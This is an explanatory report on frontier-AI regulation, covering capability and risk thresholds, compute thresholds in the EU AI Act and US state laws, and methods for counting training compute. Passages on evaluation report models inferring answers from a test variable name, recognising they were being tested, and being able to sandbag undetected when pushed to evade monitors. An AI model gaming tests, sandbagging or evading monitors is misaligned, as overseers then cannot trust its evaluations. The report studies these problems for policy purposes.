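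Outsiders can only partly check these findings. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before both Mythos 5 and 5.1.

Anthropic also splits access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable, the version for general use. In practice, both companies released their models and used tested capabilities to decide who may use them.

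### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold states how likely and how large a harm may become. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the form a risk threshold might take: a model must not raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

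Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 2%, and the rule allows a model to add half a percentage point. A model that would raise the chance to 3% breaks the rule. If its developer adds monitoring and vets its users, and the chance rises only to 2.3%, the model complies, although it is as capable as before. Under a capability threshold, the result is the same in both cases, and the effect of the safeguards must be judged separately.

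Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, since they address the harm people want to prevent. But risk is hard to estimate. A developer would need to know how many attackers there are, what they want, how good the defences are and how much the model changes the odds, often for a kind of event that has never happened. Testing what a model can do is much easier. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In their view, regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

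OpenAI's framework defines the size of a severe harm but gives no acceptable probability, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. Anthropic has moved closer to judging risk directly. According to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, version 3.0 of the RSP, adopted in February 2026, put less weight on whether a model crosses a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment. But that assessment is expressed in phrases such as "very low" risk, which a regulator could hardly enforce.

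### Using a test result as a legal trigger

Test results come late in a model's development. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it learned that the model might be Critical, and a law triggered only by a finished evaluation could not have required tight security during Astra's training. Developers can trigger safeguards earlier by testing intermediate versions and acting on forecasts. OpenAI applies its Critical safeguards to models it expects to reach that level, and it tightened controls on Astra 25 days before the final decision, when it could no longer rule the level out. A law would therefore work better if it applied once a developer could not rule out that a model had reached a given level, rather than once tests had proved it. A compute threshold can serve as a first filter, so that a developer knows before training that it will have to run the tests.

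Tests also stop distinguishing between models once scores get too close to the maximum, which is called saturation. By September 2026, seven months after its first High model, OpenAI had retired two saturated evaluations that it used to identify High capability in cybersecurity. It was considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above as well.

Other tests had flaws. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different known vulnerability and used that instead. In a biology test, some interim versions inferred that each question had only one right answer from a software variable whose name contained "single_true". A statute that named particular tests would soon be out of date, so the law would have to let an agency replace them, preferably with unpublished material.

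A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. On the know-how test in the table, Astra scored well below or well above the 80% mark depending only on the treatment of refusals. The browser attack took 29 hours, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

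A legal duty would make this worse, because a developer that tested half-heartedly would have lighter obligations. The rule would have to require testing a version of the model with refusals removed, using the best available tools and long runs with several attempts. Even then, a regulator should treat a low score as provisional and require new tests when better methods appear.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The earlier GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. The tests checked whether the model would deceive or sabotage. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

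The corresponding worry for a capability threshold is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. This is evidence that the model can hide an ability, but not that it did so in its real evaluations. The framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate of the model's true performance.

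The most awkward problem for a legislature is that the developer designs the tests, runs them and judges the results. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 is one example. Another is a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its own protection stronger than the competitor's and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, but it doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

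The usual remedy is to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic already use some, but the companies control the terms. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They rate the best current practice at the lowest level and want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

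Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three options for who decides a system's level. Developers can do it quickly but without independent verification. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would publish its criteria and the evidence it asks for. That would remove the conflict of interest in developers classifying their own systems, provided the body had staff skilled enough to run the tests and a right to see unreleased models.

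### What the laws require

Existing laws mostly let developers set the capability threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute describes a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify how capable a model must be before safeguards become compulsory. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that paired published safety protocols with annual outside audits.

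Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capability, including at least one that their model has not reached, but they choose the tiers themselves. The European Commission can separately designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even when the model was trained with less compute than the AI Act's threshold.

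A company that is legally required to follow its own published policy can face penalties for breaking it, but the company can also change the policy. Under such a law, Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 would raise the question of whether the company had disclosed the change. A regulator who thought the new threshold was too high would have no threshold of its own to enforce.

A legislature that wanted a firmer rule could specify the harm and describe the dangerous ability in law, in language about as general as OpenAI's definition of Critical, and have an agency choose the tests and the threshold scores. The agency would also need the authority to make the final decision on whether a model had reached the threshold. The Astra evidence suggests that this would often require judgement, because the model broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it is unclear whether two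 systems satisfy the word "many" in OpenAI's definition.

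## Setting the number and its legal effect

Most lawmakers have avoided that kind of judgement by writing a threshold number of operations into the law. The EU and the American states chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. The wording around the number matters at least as much, because it determines whether anyone can argue for exempting a model above the threshold or extend the rule to one below it.

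In the three state laws in the table, a "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text (an indication only) | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | In force; duties began on 2 August 2025 |
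| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption), or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | In force; duties began on 2 August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | More than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
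| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast networking | Report the cluster's existence, location and total power | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | All: publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days. Large: also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
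| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of supervision | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in New York. Large: also pay for a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |

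*California SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model in nearly identical words. It is a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks, whose training has used more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". That total includes any later training by the developer.

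Neither the EU number nor the state numbers appear to have changed in late 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates amendments to the Act up to 27 July 2026, still gave 10²⁵ in late November. An internal Commission note from early in the year listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. New York's governor signed a substantial rewrite of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the rewrite kept 10²⁶. Illinois adopted the same number on 6 July, when its governor signed the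 law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

### Where the numbers came from

Drafters set these numbers close to the largest models of their day rather than deriving them from a measured level of danger. The AI Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and call for an "initial threshold" on that basis. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's threshold was just below the training compute of the best-known model of the time.

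The 2023 American executive order set its threshold at about five times GPT-4's training compute, above any model then in use. The EU and US thresholds probably differ because the EU wanted to impose duties on the existing leaders, while the US government wanted early notice of the next generation. California, New York and Illinois later used the order's number and its phrase about integer or floating-point operations. By then the largest models had reached that number, so it now covers real products.

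The Commission's lower number has a similar history. Its draft guidelines suggested that a model trained with 10²² FLOP was probably a general-purpose model, and the final version raised this to 10²³. Freshfields notes that fewer models will presumptively qualify as a result. The tenfold change suggests that the Commission was deciding how many developers to burden, which is reasonable, rather than reporting a finding about models. Likewise, a drafter could defend choosing 10²⁵ over 2 × 10²⁵ only by saying that the threshold had to be set somewhere.

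### The lower line for biology, and the line for clusters

The executive order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the order of letters in DNA or of amino acids in proteins, was a thousand times lower than its general one. This is probably because these models learn one subject from comparatively little data, so they can become good at it with far less compute than a chatbot that has to learn from most of what people have written. The feared harm is also severe, because a model that helps design useful proteins might help design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Given the hundredfold difference in compute that Heim and Koessler estimate, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed essentially all such tools.

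The lower threshold ended with the order, and no law in the table replaced it. The state laws cover only foundation models, so they don't apply to a tool trained solely on protein sequences, whatever its size. The AI Act's compute presumption also applies only to general-purpose models.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the cluster threshold applied to clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition matters because chips can share one large training run efficiently only if they exchange results quickly. Poorly connected machines could have the same total speed but be much less useful for training a frontier model.

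With the A100 chip's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, a developer would need about 320,000 chips to reach the line:

10²⁰ FLOP/s ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip) ≈ 320,000 chips

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at top speed, or about 29 days at 40% of top speed. The owner of a reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model in about a month. At top speed, the same cluster could reach the biological threshold of 10²³ operations in under 17 minutes, so a training run of that size is small by the standards of the largest developers.

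### A presumption, with a way out and a way in

The EU uses its compute threshold as evidence about a model, not to define which models are regulated. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Commission (2025) restates both routes in its guidelines for providers.

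Article 52, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve compute for large runs well in advance, so the duty will often arise before training has finished. The provider then takes on the duties in the table. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), these include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

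*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) confirms that providers may contest the presumption. Under Article 52, a provider can argue, when it submits its notification, that the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

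A company might use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, mostly on video, that makes good short films but does badly at reasoning, coding and science. It could submit those results and argue that its model is nowhere near the most advanced. Arguing that it had excellent safeguards would fit the Act less well, because the presumption is about what the model can do. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that the Commission should accept few such requests. The developer has to produce the evidence, which is sensible because it has the model and the test results.

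For a model below the line, the Commission has to make the case. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
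- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a passing score, which makes designations hard to predict. The Commission can designate a model with modest capabilities because many businesses depend on it, or a little-used model because of what it can do. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and must give new and detailed reasons. More precise criteria seem unlikely soon, because the internal note that LexisNexis describes put work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside in 2026.

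The 10²³ indication for general-purpose models has less legal force than the presumption. Freshfields explains that a model above it does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or sharpen images. A model below it can still qualify if it handles a wide enough range of tasks. Most developers can use the number to avoid a long argument about what "general-purpose" means, but unusual cases remain open.

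### The American bright line

The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model above 10²⁶ operations. They contain no procedure for rebutting that classification or extending it to models below the threshold. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic AI research, and it also exempts Empire AI, a state research consortium.

A bright line helps a state government because developers can work out before training whether the law will apply, and the agency doesn't need staff who can judge a model's capabilities. The agency also won't have to defend a contested designation in court against a company with far more lawyers. These advantages matter more than they might for a local rule, because these laws reach well beyond their states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they apply to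 any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

The drawback of a fixed threshold is that all the duties begin at once. If the line is 10²⁶ operations, a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ triggers no duties and one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ triggers all of them, although the 2% difference is likely to be smaller than the error in anyone's count.

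The revenue test then determines how heavy the duties are. A company with wealthy investors but no sales that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. When it releases the model, it must publish a basic report covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical incidents. But it doesn't need a safety framework, or an audit in Illinois, until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. In New York and Illinois, the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers. The penalty clauses set no fine for a smaller developer that fails to publish its report or disclose an incident, so the attorney general has little means of enforcing those duties.

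Under these laws, a large developer's framework has to cover its frontier models but not its smaller ones. The laws therefore also differ from the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, in which one large model subjects the whole company to regulation.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that the first version of New York's law covered a large model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ would have cost about $84 million and been exempt. The amended law covers it. The first version also covered models made by distilling a frontier model into a smaller one, but the amendment dropped that category. The amendment therefore strengthened the law's coverage of cheap large models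 but weakened its coverage of capable small ones, which is the more serious gap, judging by o1-mini.

### One model under the EU, California and Illinois rules

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that writes text and code. In tests, the model turns newly disclosed software flaws into working attacks about as well as the best released models. Using more compute at inference could make this possible. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it samples many answers or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative rather than measured.

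Under the EU's AI Act, the ordinary duties for general-purpose models apply, because the model can generate language and its training used 80 times the Commission's indicative amount of compute. That is 80% of the systemic-risk threshold, so the model isn't presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It could still count as a systemic-risk model, because Article 51 also covers models that actually have those capabilities, and Article 52 ties the duty to notify to them. A cautious provider would therefore notify the Commission once it saw the test results, though the wording leaves room for a less cautious one to argue that the Act means the most advanced models overall and that skill in one field isn't enough.

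If the provider does not report a model, the Commission can still designate it. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, all of which matter for cyberattacks. But if only the provider has run the tests, the Commission and the scientific panel may not know that the model qualifies.

If the developer later added another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵. It would then have to notify and, if it objected, explain why its model wasn't among the most advanced. If the developer had instead started from another company's model, it would become a provider in its own right only if it had made a significant change. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative test for such a change as more than a third of the original training compute.

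In California, the model's training compute is 8% of the threshold. If the developer has never trained a larger model, it isn't a frontier developer, and SB 53 imposes no duties on it. If the developer has $10 billion in revenue and another model above 10²⁶, it is a large frontier developer, but its framework needs to cover only the other model. The statute encourages but doesn't require it to report critical incidents involving the smaller model. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that additional legislation may then be needed.

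The result in Illinois is the same. The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed the law's requirements for its frontier models, so the auditor has no reason to examine this model. Illinois also encourages but does not require incident reports on smaller models.

Even if the same developer had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the problem would not entirely disappear in either state. Both laws define catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but they count expert-level help separately only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model made a human hacker far more effective but the hacker directed each step, the attack would not clearly fall within the definition, even if it did more than $1 billion in damage.

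The California and Illinois laws provide certainty but no protection against this model. The EU can regulate it, but only if the provider is honest or the Commission is well informed. For a law aimed at safety, the EU's approach is better because a mistaken threshold doesn't by itself determine whether a model is regulated. But it is clearly better only if the Commission can find models below the threshold and is willing to regulate them.

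### How many models the lines catch

Any count of the models that meet a compute threshold is an estimate, since many leading developers don't publish their training compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported Epoch AI's count for the Commission's lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP. Around the time the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch had identified at least 201 models that met it and thought another 126 might qualify.

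Published counts of models above the 10²⁵ threshold conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30 in May 2026, while another Tech Jacks Solutions article reports 12 "notable" models as of April. Both credit Epoch AI, but neither is strong evidence because both are second-hand. A month's releases are unlikely to explain the difference, and the smaller figure may leave out models that Epoch doesn't class as notable. Twelve looks like a safe minimum and a figure above 30 more likely, especially as Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

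Far fewer models exceed 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring put the number at "only a handful" in mid-2026, after Illinois passed its law. The American laws therefore cover perhaps a fifth as many models as the EU presumption, or fewer, though both counts are very rough.

Official records should eventually improve on these estimates. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. New York and Illinois must publish the names of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements. Those names will show how many companies the laws cover, but not how many models each company has.

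## Counting the compute of a training run

Anyone checking whether a model is above a threshold can estimate its training compute from the model's design or from how long its chips ran. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, is a good worked example because the company published the inputs for both methods. By either method, its training compute is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below the threshold in the American state laws.

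### From the model's design

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, training consists of a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, in which the program works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass takes about four. The program has to work out how the error depends on each parameter, and also how it depends on the numbers that came from the previous layer of the model, so that it can continue the calculation there. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

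training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 15.6 trillion training tokens for the 405-billion-parameter model:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total for pre-training.

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same sequence. NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training this model on one sequence, about 9% more than the formula gives for 8,192 tokens. The same increase across all of pre-training would bring the total to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap widens with longer sequences. Meta later trained the model on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length attention would more than double the compute per token.

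The European Commission accepts the formula for some models with far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. For an input of 128,000 tokens, that is about 10,700 parameters, and every modern language model has far more. Providers therefore can't rely on the test to tell them when the formula is badly wrong.

Llama 3.1 is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates the compute of open models this way. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct count is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but using all 1 trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶. The mistake would move the model from below the EU and state thresholds to above both.

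### From the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that goes into the training calculation. It is always below 100%, partly because chips wait for data and for results from one another.

Meta reports 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405-billion-parameter model. (Its model card also gives a figure of 39.3 million hours, but that covers three models.) According to NVIDIA, an H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s at the precision Meta used:

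30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at top speed

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.1 × 10²⁶ ≈ 35% utilisation

The two methods agree at 35% utilisation only because the 35% was derived from the first method's answer. An independent check needs a measured speed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 38% to 43% of the peak. At that speed for all 30.84 million chip-hours, the chips would have done 4.2 to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11% to 26% more than the formula gives. Attention explains part of the difference. Interruptions may explain some of the rest, since a stalled chip still uses up chip-hours.

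Utilisation is the least reliable input, as Meta's figures for its two smaller models show. The table is based on an assumed 15 trillion training tokens for each of them.

| Llama 3.1 model | Pre-training, from the design | H100-hours | Total at top speed | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
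| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 35% |

The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. A cloud provider that knew only the chip-hours and assumed the same would estimate about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The design method gives about half that for pre-training, which is below the threshold. The true total could lie between the two, because some of the chip-hours may have gone into later training that the formula doesn't include.

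A developer that measures utilisation also has to decide whether to count repeated operations. To save memory, a training program may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do eight operations per parameter instead of six. The Commission lets providers leave out the repeated operations, which keeps the hardware count consistent with the design count.

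### Why the count ignores precision

Chips can store numbers at different precisions. A 16-bit number can represent a value more exactly than an 8-bit number, but it takes up twice as much memory and arithmetic on it is slower. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit rate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in a 16-bit format, so combining the 8-bit peak with 35% utilisation would give about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, double the right answer.

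The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. This makes sense if the count is meant to describe how much training a model has had, because the number of operations depends on the parameters and the tokens, which don't change with precision. If Meta had trained the same model at 8 bits with the same utilisation, it would have needed only about 15.4 million chip-hours, but the count would still have been 3.8 × 10²⁵.

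For a rule about models, it is better to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The drawback is that a threshold becomes cheaper to reach as developers move to lower precision. A drafter could correct for this by giving an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, much as US export controls do when they rate chips. But a developer could then halve its count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, and the resulting model might be nearly as capable.

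### What the Commission counts

The AI Act bases its systemic-risk threshold on "cumulative" compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to calculate it. The general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards the systemic-risk threshold? |
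|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (text or other material produced by a model) that the public can't access | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models that the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The annex doesn't name it, but the general rule covers it |
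| Training a separate model to score attempts during reinforcement learning | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| A failed attempt at the main training run | The annex doesn't name it; probably not, if the developer reuses nothing |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

For a model without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower total of only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Compute used to generate private synthetic data therefore doesn't count toward the indicative threshold of 10²³ for general-purpose models.

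Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning takes some interpretation. The parameter updates clearly count. Before each update, the model also has to produce attempts at a task, which can take a lot of compute. A provider should count this compute too, including for attempts it discards, because producing them is so similar to generating private synthetic data. The Commission exempts the compute used to train a separate scoring model but doesn't say whether running that model to score the attempts counts, though under the general rule it probably should.

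How much of a failed run's compute counts depends on whether any of the work ends up in the final model. If a run fails after a month and the developer starts again from scratch, the lost month contributes only what the staff learned from it, and the Commission excludes compute that helps only in that way. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute that produced the copy counts, but the compute used for later work that was lost probably doesn't.

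The exemption for the compute used to train larger models matters most for capable small models. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models after pre-training. Under the Commission's rules, the total for the 8-billion-parameter model would include the compute used to generate any private training data with the large model. It would exclude the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model, which is more than 50 times the small model's own pre-training compute. If the large model's compute counted in full, every small model that learned from it would cross the threshold, however weak it was. But the exemption also makes the count a poor guide to how a small model became capable.

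### Estimates and the margin of error

Because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, it can use expected figures in either formula. This is fairly easy for pre-training, since the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance. Lockwood reports in *Llama 3.1* that Meta used 2,048 servers. With eight chips per server, the run's 30.84 million chip-hours come to about 78 days. Meta could have predicted before training began that the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about three weeks.

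Later training is harder to forecast because a developer may extend it if the model keeps improving. The total can also rise after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released just below the threshold could therefore cross it months later.

The provider's estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵, and any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ is compatible with a model over the threshold. The margin allows for honest error, but a provider in that range would be wise to notify anyway or refine its estimate. Regulators depend heavily on providers' honesty because, as *Hardware-Level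 Governance of AI Compute* observes, the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves.

### A model just below the line

In an invented example, a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The developer's own 400-billion-parameter model generated 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and the developer selected 100 billion of them to include in the 15 trillion. The developer then fine-tunes the new model and applies reinforcement learning. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, rather than the six for training, because it needs only the forward pass.

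| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.00 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 1% of pre-training | 0.09 × 10²⁴ | 9.09 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: producing 1 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.29 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the parameters on those attempts | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.89 × 10²⁴ |
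| Writing 1 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 10.69 × 10²⁴ |

The total is 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The total would be 9.97 × 10²⁴ if the developer could count only the synthetic tokens it kept, or 9.89 × 10²⁴ if the synthetic data were publicly accessible. Both figures are just below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the presumption would not apply in either case.

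A developer who left out the synthetic data by mistake would also report 9.89 × 10²⁴, which is well within 30% of the correct total. The Commission would struggle to tell this mistake from a deliberate omission unless the provider's documentation listed what it had included. That list may be more useful to a rule-maker than a narrower margin of error, because an official can check whether a category is missing without repeating the calculation.

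### What the American state laws count

California, New York and Illinois share a definition that covers later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not mention synthetic data, prescribe a method for counting compute or set a margin of error.

If every amount of compute in the table were ten times larger, training alone would take 9.89 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.07 × 10²⁶. The developer could argue that generating the data was preparation for training, which would keep the model below the states' threshold, but a state attorney general could argue that the data had no purpose except training. The definition doesn't settle the question, though a short list of what counts, like the Commission's, would have.

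The states explicitly count integer operations, which work on whole numbers. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that did part of its training in integer arithmetic might try to exclude that part in the EU. A drafter could close this gap by adding integer operations to the Act's wording.

### Modifying another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission treats that much compute as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

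For Llama 3.1 405B, using the pre-training figure:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At Meta's utilisation, that would take about 10.3 million H100-hours. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. At the 1% of pre-training compute that Heim and Koessler consider typical, it would use about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3% of the amount needed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

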